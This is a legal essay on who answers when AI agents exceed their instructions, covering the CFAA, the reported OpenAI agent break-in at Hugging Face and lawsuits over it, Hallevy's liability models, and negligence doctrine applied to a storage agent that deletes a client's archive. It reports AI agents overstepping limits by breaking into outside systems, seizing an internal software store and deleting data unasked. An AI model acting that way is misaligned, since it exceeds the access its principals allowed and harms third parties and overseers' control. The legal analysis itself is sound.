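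Nobody doubted that Comet's users meant to visit Amazon. Intent is harder to establish when an agent enters a system its user never mentioned, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Even if a court treated that access as the user's, a prosecutor would still have to show that the user accessed the system intentionally. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Mike Masnick describes a general view that the CFAA probably does not cover such incidents, partly because no human decided to break in.

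The legal news site Above the Law disagrees, arguing that the statute requires intention rather than malice and that the models were deliberately trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. That is a fair description of what the models did, but the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the Ninth Circuit reads "whoever" as excluding tools. One of the judges had asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, but the court did not need to answer. If only a person can commit the offence, the model's aims can't meet the intent requirement unless some other rule attributes them to a person.

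Federal prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew, when the access took place, why it was unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) takes this requirement from Justice Department policy and interviews lawyers who disagree about what it means for AI companies. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, argues that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim not to know that its agents could do this, so the next incident would be "at a minimum knowing".

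Kajunju moves too quickly from knowing that an agent *can* break in to knowing that it *will*. A company that has seen three break-ins in thousands of tests knows about a risk. If it runs the same test again with the same weak barriers, it may well be reckless, but it is not practically certain of a fourth break-in. Alston & Bird's advisory also blurs the difference between risk and practical certainty. It suggests that if someone gives a capable agent a vague instruction, a court might ask whether a break-in was foreseeable enough to satisfy the statute's mental-state requirement. The trial judge in *Woollin* similarly substituted risk for practical certainty, and the Lords overturned the murder conviction because of it.

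Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA does refer to recklessness. It applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that a company could fall under it by testing a model's hacking ability with safeguards off and some outside connection. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A company that recklessly let its agents out would therefore meet the damage requirement but not the access requirement.

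They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. Morris wrote the program to get into other people's computers, though it spread without further instructions from him and did far more damage than he expected, as a runaway agent might. The court held that the statute, as it then stood, required him to intend the unauthorised access, which he did, but not the damage. His case would support convicting a user who sends an agent to break into one network and finds that it has disabled fifty, but it gives much less support for convicting a user whose agent was never supposed to leave the test.

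In the storage case, the firm had given the agent access to its files, so a charge of unauthorised access would probably fail at the start. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their access when they enter files or folders off limits to them, not when they misuse files they are allowed to open. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) fits better. It covers someone who knowingly sends a command to a computer and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Deleting data counts as damage, but the damage has to be intentional, so none of the three users would be guilty, including the one who had watched two deletions.

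### Ohm's testimony and the case for new law

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI agents are exposing gaps in the law on cyberattacks. He said that if you took any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", it would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

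The exercise works because an employee has a mind. When an employee knowingly breaks into another company's servers, a prosecutor can charge the employee and may be able to charge the company too. When an agent takes the same steps, the logs show what it did, but no person had the intention that the offence requires. Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Sokhansanj identifies the same problem in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Just Security, 2026), writing that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act now that agents put that assumption in doubt.

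Ohm recommended changes by Congress and did not propose that courts start calling such break-ins intentional. He proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He also suggested amending the CFAA to let consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The Act already lets victims sue, but only over a violation of its provisions, so a victim who can't prove intentional access under the main offences loses the civil claim too.

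An executive order of June 2026 directs the Justice Department to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. As Alston & Bird point out, the order does not widen the hacking statute, so prosecutors still have to prove the same mental states.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

A case in California may show how far a differently worded statute can reach. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit seeks court orders against OpenAI, including a ban on further unauthorised access, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

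LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code. That law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer system. This wording is easier to satisfy than the CFAA's because "knowingly" can be a weaker requirement than "intentionally", and "causes to be accessed" covers someone who brings about the access without entering the system personally.

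LASST cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, to counter the argument that the agents acted on their own. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but OpenAI can still deny that it acted knowingly, which LASST must prove. The section also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents did not break into LASST's computers. LASST says it was itself injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief people on the incident.

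LASST's best evidence of knowledge is a sequence of dates. The complaint alleges that agents had taken control of an internal software store, that OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and that the agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the suit's argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. If the dates are right, OpenAI knew that its agents would attack systems inside the company. On the narrow view, it *knowingly* caused access to Hugging Face only if it was also practically certain that the agents would get out and attack someone else. The complaint also quotes reasoning in which agents called their conduct "out of scope and unethical", but that is evidence of what OpenAI knew only if someone there read it in time.

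The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim against Perplexity under the same California law because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. Here OpenAI was itself the user, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity could count against OpenAI. But a California court does not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous technology without enough safeguards and calls the break-in one of "80 known incidents", while OpenAI says the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces. An accusation of missing safeguards is mainly about carelessness, which is easier to prove than knowledge. Neither suit appears to have led to a ruling by early December 2026.

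### Harms for which nobody answers

The main objection to this view is that it leaves nobody responsible for some serious harms. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it, which requires being able to predict it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

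Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who should be held responsible. The programmer may have warned of the risk, and can't control what the weapon later learns. The commander did not choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow thought fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

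A defender of the narrow view can reply that people who lacked intent can usually still be held liable on other grounds. Woollin's conviction was reduced from murder to manslaughter. The judges in *Pembliton* indicated that the conviction might have stood if the jury had found that he knew the window was there and threw the stone recklessly. Congress can also create lesser offences for cases involving AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill on agents and hacking, and Roll Call reports that Hawley wants it to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer, compares the AI companies to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible for leaving the cage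 unlocked, despite not intending what the tiger did.

Civil claims are also available. Ohm told the subcommittee that negligence, product liability and laws against unfair business practices could all apply to AI companies. The client in the storage case could also sue the firm without proving intent. But these claims have limits. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that liability law needs to change before AI companies will be held responsible for what their systems do.

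These replies work better for the storage case than for Sparrow's weapon. A client who has lost an archive mostly needs compensation, which civil law can provide without finding a culprit. Compensation seems inadequate for the killing of prisoners, and if everyone involved took proper care, no lesser offence applies either. Hacking law also has a gap, since the CFAA has no offence of carelessly letting an agent into someone else's system. Calling the break-in intentional would fill that gap but would convict people of something they did not do. A new offence of reckless deployment would fill much of the gap without that problem.

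In a more cynical version of the objection, users arrange not to know what their agents do. The law addresses this through the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a company that copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, not merely fail to investigate.

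Suppose the user who had watched two deletions suspects that most of the old archives belong to clients, and tells staff not to send the ownership list. A court could treat that user as knowing whose data it was, but not as knowing that the agent would delete it. If the user had also refused to read test results showing that the agent deleted data without being asked in 20% of runs, a court applying wilful blindness could at most treat the user as knowing of a 20% risk. Running the agent anyway might be reckless, but the user would still not have known that it would delete the archive.

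## The view that users answer for departures they could foresee: criminal law

If two people plan a burglary and one of them attacks the householder, a court has to decide whether the other is also guilty of the attack. English-speaking countries have had a rule for such cases for more than 250 years. The traditional rule held people responsible for an accomplice's extra crimes if those crimes were foreseeable, even if they were unwanted. Some legal scholars have proposed the same rule for people whose AI systems go beyond their instructions.

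### When an accomplice goes further than planned

Someone who helps or encourages a crime is guilty of the same offence as the person who carries it out, so the lookout at a bank robbery is guilty of robbery along with the gunman. It is harder to decide whether the lookout is also guilty when the gunman does something that nobody agreed on. In the UK Supreme Court judgment *R v Jogee*, Lords Hughes and Toulson (2016) discuss an answer that the judge Sir Michael Foster gave in 1762. In Foster's example, A advises B to rob C, and B kills C because C resists or to hide the robbery. In Foster's view, A is guilty of the murder too, since it was a probable consequence of the advice. But if B had ignored the advice and committed a completely different kind of crime, only B would have been guilty.

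American lawyers call this the "natural and probable consequences" rule. It has four steps:

1. The defendant intentionally helps or encourages someone to commit a crime.
2. In the course of that crime, the other person commits a second one.
3. A reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the second crime as a likely result of the first.
4. The defendant is then guilty of both crimes, whatever they personally foresaw or wanted.

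In the previous section, a user orders a break-in to read a competitor's private email. Suppose a human hacker does the work and wipes the account to hide the intrusion. Transferred intent does not cover the destruction, but under the natural and probable consequences rule, the user is guilty of it if a reasonable person would have expected a hacker to cover their tracks this way.

The rule is much harder to apply if the hacker is an AI agent. It makes the user guilty of a second crime that someone else commits, and software that is not a legal person cannot commit a crime. The rule also requires that the user planned a first crime, so it excludes all three storage users, because cutting a bill is legal.

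### Hallevy's three models

The law professor Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for what AI systems do in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), and they have shaped much of the later discussion. But *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) reports that no major EU initiative, and few national ones, had adapted criminal liability to AI.

In the first model, "perpetration via another", the AI is an innocent instrument. Under the existing criminal law doctrine of *innocent agency*, an adult who gets a young child to steal, or has an unsuspecting nurse give a patient poison, is the perpetrator, and the child or nurse is not guilty. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, explain that a court would combine what the machine did with what the human intended. The perpetrator could be the developer or the user, depending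 on who deliberately set the system up to commit the offence.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, thinks innocent agency is the wrong label because an AI system is itself an instrument, not a person used as one. Whoever commits a crime with it does so directly, as if pulling a trigger. Coco admits that the label makes little practical difference, because either way the user must have had the state of mind that the offence requires. The model therefore covers a user who wanted the client's archive gone and used the agent to delete it, but it does not cover a divergence that the user neither wanted nor expected.

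Hallevy's second model, "natural-probable-consequence liability", is meant for divergences. Lagioia and Sartor explain how it applies depending on whether the user was already planning a crime. If the user planned no crime but took an unreasonable risk, they are guilty only of offences that can be committed recklessly or negligently. If the user did plan a crime and the AI went beyond it, they are also guilty of the unplanned offence, provided that it was a probable consequence of the plan. In both cases, the prosecution doesn't have to show that the user wanted the divergence or even thought of it, only that a reasonable user would have foreseen it.

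An obvious defence is that the system was unpredictable, a trait Matthias described and Gless, Silverman and Weigend also attribute to robots. A post on the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law-school site, argues that this is no excuse, because launching an unpredictable system calls for care. That is a good reason to expect precautions, but it cannot show that a particular result was *probable*. If knowing that an agent might do something unexpected were enough, every divergence would count as foreseeable and the third step of the rule would exclude nothing.

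The third model, direct liability, would make the AI system itself guilty if it met every element of an offence, including the mental one. Lagioia and Sartor think AI systems can have something like the intentions and beliefs that criminal law requires, but say no system can be guilty until the law makes it a legal person. Coco reports that most international lawyers reject the idea, partly because a machine lacks the conscious awareness that guilt requires. Direct liability would not excuse the user, since two parties can be guilty of the same crime. It could even make users easier to convict, because the accomplice rule requires a second crime, and there would be one if the agent that wiped the email account had itself committed an offence.

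### A bot with a random choice built in

Lagioia and Sartor test these models on the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik made in 2014. Once a week, it bought one random item from a darknet marketplace with a budget of $100 in Bitcoin. Its purchases, which the group exhibited in Switzerland, included fake designer jeans, 200 cigarettes, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills. The public prosecutor's office in St. Gallen seized the pills and the bot. Three months later, the office dropped the case and returned the bot, reasoning that public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the drugs.

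That decision left open whether the artists had intended to buy drugs, so Lagioia and Sartor vary the facts. If the artists had sent the bot to buy drugs, they would be guilty in the ordinary way. If the bot had then also bought weapons, they would be guilty of that under the natural and probable consequences rule, provided that purchase was a probable result. If the artists had overlooked the danger, their guilt would depend on whether the offence covers recklessness or negligence. They had put no restrictions on what the bot could buy, and had released it where an illegal purchase was very likely. If the artists had not been at fault at all, nobody would be guilty, though they might have to pay compensation.

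The artists were probably more involved in the real case than the version in which they overlooked the danger suggests. They deliberately chose the marketplace and built in the random selection, which was the point of their project. If they knew that drugs were among the goods on sale, their instruction amounted to "buy whatever comes up, including drugs", which is close to a conditional purpose. The storage user neither asked for nor wanted the variation between an agent's runs, which is a by-product of how language models work. It is therefore fairer to treat the artists than the storage user as having chosen each possible result.

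### Guilty of an intentional crime without intending it

The strongest objection to the natural and probable consequences rule is that it lets a court convict someone of an intentional crime on proof of mere foreseeability, which is the standard for carelessness. Suppose the user who wanted to read the competitor's email had broken in personally and clicked "delete all" by mistake. That user would not be guilty of intentionally destroying the account, and it would be odd to find the same user guilty of it because an agent did the clicking.

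The Model Penal Code rejected the rule for this reason. Under section 2.06, an accomplice to an offence must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating that offence, and a purpose of promoting some other crime is not enough. If the offence depends on a result, such as a death, the accomplice must have the state of mind about that result that the offence requires. Many American courts kept the rule anyway.

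*Senate Bill No. 1437* (2018) then narrowed the rule in California by changing the law of murder. Malice, the state of mind that murder requires, can no longer be imputed to someone solely because they took part in a crime. The Legislature declared that guilt of murder must rest on a person's own actions and "subjective mens rea", meaning what that person actually had in mind. In *People v. Gentile*, Justice Liu held for the California Supreme Court that the change also bars second-degree murder convictions under the rule. But the bill did not abolish the rule for crimes in general, so it offers little protection to someone whose accomplice destroys data.

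*R v Jogee* concerned a killing in Leicester in June 2011. Two men, Jogee and Hirsi, went back to a house late at night after an evening of drink and drugs. Hirsi fatally stabbed a man in the hallway while Jogee was outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part and realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause really serious harm.

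The judge was following *Chan Wing-Siu*, a decision from the 1980s. Unlike Foster's rule, it required the defendant to foresee the further crime personally, but foreseeing it as a possibility was enough. Hughes and Toulson concluded that the law had taken "a wrong turn" by treating foresight as equivalent to an intention to assist, when it is only evidence from which a jury may infer that intention. They pointed out that under *Chan Wing-Siu* the prosecution had to prove less against the helper than against the man with the knife. Jogee's murder conviction could not stand, and at a retrial a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Lagioia and Sartor, writing three years after the judgment, still list English law among the systems that apply the natural and probable consequences rule.

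*Jogee* is about human accomplices, but its principle also applies to users of AI agents. The judges relied on section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, which concerns intention in general. Under that section, a court cannot presume that people intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do, and must decide what they intended from all the evidence.

Foresight can still be strong evidence of intent. Bank robbers who carry guns usually hope not to fire them, but a jury may well conclude that they all intended to shoot if they met resistance. Hughes and Toulson would ask whether the defendant expressly or tacitly agreed to the other person going that far if the occasion arose. The same question could apply to a user. Someone who tells an agent to copy a competitor's files and "leave no trace" has probably agreed to let it delete logs, but not the competitor's whole database.

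A user who leaves the details open is still liable if the aim itself is criminal. In *Maxwell*, a case the judgment relies on, a member of a paramilitary group guided a car to a country inn. He knew that the men in it planned a violent attack, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because the attack was within the range of crimes he meant to help with. By analogy, a user who orders an agent to damage a company "however you can" intends whichever kind of damage it picks.

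Defenders of the stricter rule had argued that the public needs protection from criminal gangs. Hughes and Toulson answered that there was no sign the earlier law had failed to protect the public, since people who join in a violent attack that ends in death are guilty of at least manslaughter. Defenders had also argued that a helper often has time to think, while the person with the weapon acts on the spur of the moment. This argument applies more strongly to users of AI agents than it did to Jogee, because a user can check an agent's permissions before starting it.

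Prosecutors have a similar fallback against the user who sends an agent to spy on a competitor. In the United States, the hacking statute's recklessness offence fits this user, who intended the access. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers someone who knowingly does an unauthorised act and is reckless about whether it will impair data, and it treats causing an act as doing it. Prosecutors therefore don't need the natural and probable consequences rule for this user if they can show that the user noticed the risk.

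### Recklessness and the dangerous dog

Recklessness avoids the main objection because the defendant must have been aware of the risk. *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case, shows how courts assess repeated warnings about something its owner can't fully control. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs, which killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* reports about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. People had told Knoller to muzzle and train her dogs. She admitted she was not strong enough to hold them, but kept walking them through the building unmuzzled.

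The jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the courts disagreed about how much she had to know. The trial judge thought she had to have known that a death was highly probable. The appeal court thought it was enough that she disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court chose a standard between the two: she had to be aware that she was endangering someone's life. So a person can be guilty of second-degree murder without expecting anyone to die, but they must have been aware of the danger to life.

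The user who had watched two deletions resembles Knoller, although there were fewer warnings and much less harm. Like her, the user could have taken a simple precaution, in this case by removing the agent's permission to delete. The kind of warning also matters. If the agent had twice sent emails without asking, the user would have known that it oversteps but had less reason to think it might destroy an archive.

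Convictions are harder to get when a company's product causes the harm. Just Security describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but a jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the backup driver, who was streaming a programme at the time. She later pleaded guilty.

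Of these defendants, the backup driver is the most like a user, because her job was to watch the machine and take over if necessary. But many agents, like the one at PocketOS, act too fast for anyone to stop them. In those cases, a prosecutor would have to show that the user was reckless to start the agent with the permissions it had, knowing what it might do.

### Foreseeing a result and accepting it

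Many civil-law countries, including Germany, recognise a form of intent called *dolus eventualis*. A person has it if they foresee a result as possible and accept it, even if they would rather it did not happen. Someone who foresees the same result but trusts that it won't happen is only negligent. German lawyers call this *conscious negligence*.

A German case from 1955 shows what acceptance means. Two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They considered choking him unconscious with a leather strap but decided against it because it might kill him. They took a sandbag to knock him out instead. When the sandbag burst during the robbery, they used the strap, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld their convictions for murder. They had not wanted him to die, but they used a method they knew might kill him because they wanted the robbery to succeed.

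Recklessness and *dolus eventualis* both require the person to notice the risk, but recklessness depends on whether taking it was unreasonable, while *dolus eventualis* depends on the person's attitude to the result. If they accepted the result, they intended it. A critic could object that this attitude test favours wishful thinkers. If two users run the same agent after the same warnings, the one who assumes everything will be fine is less guilty than the one who faces the danger honestly. Courts can limit this advantage by disbelieving users who claim optimism without any basis, but then they are partly judging how reasonable the user was, which is closer to recklessness.

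International criminal law has not settled on one standard. Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and the weapon destroys a school. The general's position is like that of the storage user who had watched two deletions. Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a person normally intends a result only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read this as requiring a high degree of certainty, so the general would probably not meet that standard.

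The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard for the war crime of attacking civilians, and under it the general could be guilty. The tribunal followed a Red Cross commentary that includes anyone who, without being certain of a result, "accepts the possibility of it happening". The commentary calls this recklessness, but the wording is very close to *dolus eventualis*.

Some scholars have tried to avoid the problem with "extended joint criminal enterprise", under which members of a criminal plan answer for further crimes that were its natural and foreseeable consequence. This is the international counterpart of the natural and probable consequences rule and has the same difficulty with machines. Coco objects that somebody must still commit the further crime, and a weapon can't, because it has no legal personality. The same objection applies to holding the general responsible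 as the weapon's commander, since commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes and a weapon is not a subordinate. Coco concludes that existing law works well against people who deliberately use AI to commit atrocities, and suggests that states consider lower mental thresholds for other cases.

### The storage case under each rule

Suppose a country punishes destroying another person's data most severely when it is intentional, less when it is reckless, and least when it is negligent. The table shows the most serious of these offences that each storage user could be guilty of under each rule, assuming the user knew the archive was a client's.

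| Rule | Set no limits | Wrote "delete nothing without asking" | Had watched two deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as innocent instrument | None | None | None |
| Natural and probable consequences, as a rule about accomplices | None, because there was no planned crime | None, for the same reason | None, for the same reason |
| Natural-probable-consequence model for AI | Negligent, if a reasonable user would have foreseen the deletion | Probably none | At least negligent |
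| Foresight as evidence of intent (*Jogee*) | None | None | Intentional, but only if a jury infers intent from the foresight |
| Recklessness | None | None, unless the user knew that the agent loses such limits | Reckless, if the risk was substantial and unjustified |
| *Dolus eventualis* | None | None, if the user trusted the limit | Intentional, if the user accepted the loss |

The rules differ most over the user who had watched two deletions. Depending on the rule, this user could be guilty of nothing, of a careless or reckless offence, or of an intentional one. Under *Jogee*, a jury would probably not infer intent from two earlier deletions alone, because the user gained nothing from losing a client's data and could have met the goal in other ways.

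In Germany, the result would depend on what the user thought before starting the agent. A user who thought "if it takes some client archives too, so be it" accepted the loss and therefore intended it. One who thought "it probably won't happen again" was consciously negligent, and would not be guilty under the German offence of deleting data, which requires intent. In England, the Computer Misuse Act would probably cover neither user. Although the Act refers to recklessness, it also requires the user to know that the act is unauthorised, and both users believed they were running an ordinary clean-up of the firm's own storage.

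The assumption that the user knew who owned the archive also matters, as the tenant's case in *Smith* showed. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), which Hughes and Toulson cite, a builder sold a house for more than the legal maximum and hid the extra payment from the solicitors who handled the sale. The court quashed two solicitors' convictions for helping the builder because they did not know about the payment that made the sale a crime. Similarly, a user who believed that every old archive belonged to the firm might have been willing to lose one, but would have accepted only the loss of the firm's own files.

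## Foreseeability in negligence: what a careful user should have expected

A user who honestly believed that every old archive belonged to the firm has a good defence to a criminal charge but a weaker one to a claim for damages. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and burned the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had used his own best judgment, but the court held him to the care a person of ordinary prudence would take.

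To prove civil negligence, the client in the storage case would not have to show that the user wanted the archive gone, expected to lose it or thought about it at all. This is why lawyers usually turn to negligence when they can't prove intent. An ordinary lapse of care is enough, whereas the Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care for criminal negligence.

### What the client has to prove

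The client must prove that the user owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and that the loss falls within the scope of the user's liability. Most American lawyers still call this last element "proximate cause". American courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and juries usually decide the rest.

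Duty is usually easy to establish for physical injuries. The general American rule, which Day on Torts quotes in *A New Way of Looking at Duty and Causation*, covers conduct that creates "a risk of physical harm". Deleted data doesn't fit that rule well, and courts are wary of duties to prevent purely financial loss, because one careless act can cost many people money. The storage firm had agreed to look after its client's data, so a court could readily find a duty, and the contract may impose one anyway. A stranger whose data the agent wiped would find it harder to establish a duty. Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that developers should owe a duty even for economic loss when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

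A user breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent. Likewise, if ten users carelessly give the same instruction, only the one whose agent deletes a client's archive has to pay, because the other nine have nobody to compensate.

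Factual cause depends on whether the loss would have happened without the carelessness. The client must show that the breach more likely than not caused the loss, which courts often describe as a likelihood above 50%, according to Robertson (2009). Suppose the carelessness was failing to state a limit. In the small experiment by Qu and colleagues, one model overstepped in 15.8% of runs without a passage on the scope of consent and in 3.9% with it. If the passage never causes an overstep, it would have prevented about 12 of every 16 oversteps, so the chance that its absence caused a given one is about 75%. But if stating the limit lowered the rate only from 20% to 17.4%, a drop as small as the one they found for another model in their main test, the chance would be 13% and the client would lose. These rates are averages over many scenarios, and a log of the actual run would be better evidence.

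Factual cause can also be missing when the carelessness is obvious. In one version of the storage case, the agent moves old folders to a cheaper tier, where an automatic rule erases them. A firm that did not require approval for deletions may have been careless, but requiring it would not have stopped the agent from moving the folders.

If nobody can tell what happened because the user was careless, a court may shift the burden of proof to the user. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw them drown, partly because there was no lifeguard, so the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths. A firm that switched off its agent's logs might face a similar argument.

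### How broadly to describe the harm

Whether a loss was foreseeable depends heavily on how we describe it. Hardly anyone could predict that an agent would search a particular folder, misread a date, classify a client's archive as abandoned and delete it at 2 a.m. But it is easy to predict that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong one. A broad description covers every event that a narrower one covers, so it is always at least as probable. The client will therefore describe the loss broadly, and the user will describe it narrowly.

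In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that damage in negligence must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". It rejected an older rule that made a careless person pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The case arose in 1951, when the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil in Sydney harbour. According to Casebriefs' *Overseas Tankship UK Ltd v Morts Dock Engineering Co Ltd*, workmen at a nearby wharf dropped molten metal, which set fire to floating cotton waste and then the oil. The trial judge found that the shipowner could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

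The oil had also foreseeably fouled the wharf's slipways, but that did not make the shipowner liable for the fire. The judges pointed out that if it had, a neighbour with both oil and fire damage could recover for the fire, while one with only fire damage could not. For the same reason, a user whose agent foreseeably deletes some files is not liable for everything else the agent does in the same run.

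*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) concerned a foreseeable kind of harm that came about in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The younger boy knocked it into the hole, where paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because, as experts agreed, nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. Lord Reid wrote that a known source of danger had "behaved in an unpredictable way", a description that also fits many agent failures.

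Lord Reid accepted that a new and unexpected factor, such as a falling ceiling, could be the cause of harm instead of the defendant's fault. A user might argue that an attacker's hidden instructions are such a factor. But the Privy Council had held that people remain liable for indirect damage if they could have foreseen the events that intervened. Government security agencies publish warnings about planted instructions, so a firm would struggle to call those instructions unexpected.

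The two decisions do not settle how to define a "kind" of damage. Later in 1963, in *Doughty v Turner*, workers knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten salt. Everyone thought the material was safe, but the heat changed it chemically and the bath erupted, burning a man nearby. A burn from a splash was foreseeable, yet the Court of Appeal rejected his claim because the eruption was not foreseeable. It is hard to see why an exploding lamp counts as a kind of burning if an erupting bath does not count as a kind of splashing.

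American law offers a more principled way to choose the description. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law, limits liability to harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", as Open Casebook quotes it. A court therefore identifies why the conduct was careless, then checks whether the harm was an example of that danger. In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), the owners left a dismantled trampoline in their yard, and the wind blew it onto a road, where a driver crashed. The Supreme Court of Iowa adopted the Restatement's approach and sent the case back for trial. The risk that wind may carry a dismantled trampoline into traffic is one reason not to leave it loose near a road.

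Giving an agent permission to delete files without approval is careless because it may delete something somebody needs. The loss of the client's archive is an example of that risk, whatever steps led to it. If the agent instead emailed the archive to a competitor, the client could not rely on the user's carelessness about deletion, because a leak is a different danger. The client would need to show that the user was careless about what the agent could send.

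Under Section 29, the parties can still disagree about which risks made the conduct careless. But they have to tie their description of those risks to a precaution the user should have taken, which makes it harder to invent a convenient description afterwards.

### Settling duty by broad categories

Abungu is concerned that judges may dismiss claims too early by describing the harm narrowly at the duty stage. At that stage, some states, such as Oregon, effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow policy reasons to displace it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case.

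In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular scheduling failure, and could win before a jury heard the case. Abungu proposes that courts recognise a broad category at the duty stage, covering any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. The jury would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause, and could still find for the developer.

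The main justification is that developers chose unpredictable systems because they perform better, so unpredictability should not protect the developers. Abungu suggests that they could have used more transparent methods, such as decision trees. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a decision tree cannot do what a modern agent does. Still, developers choose to release agents they know are unpredictable.

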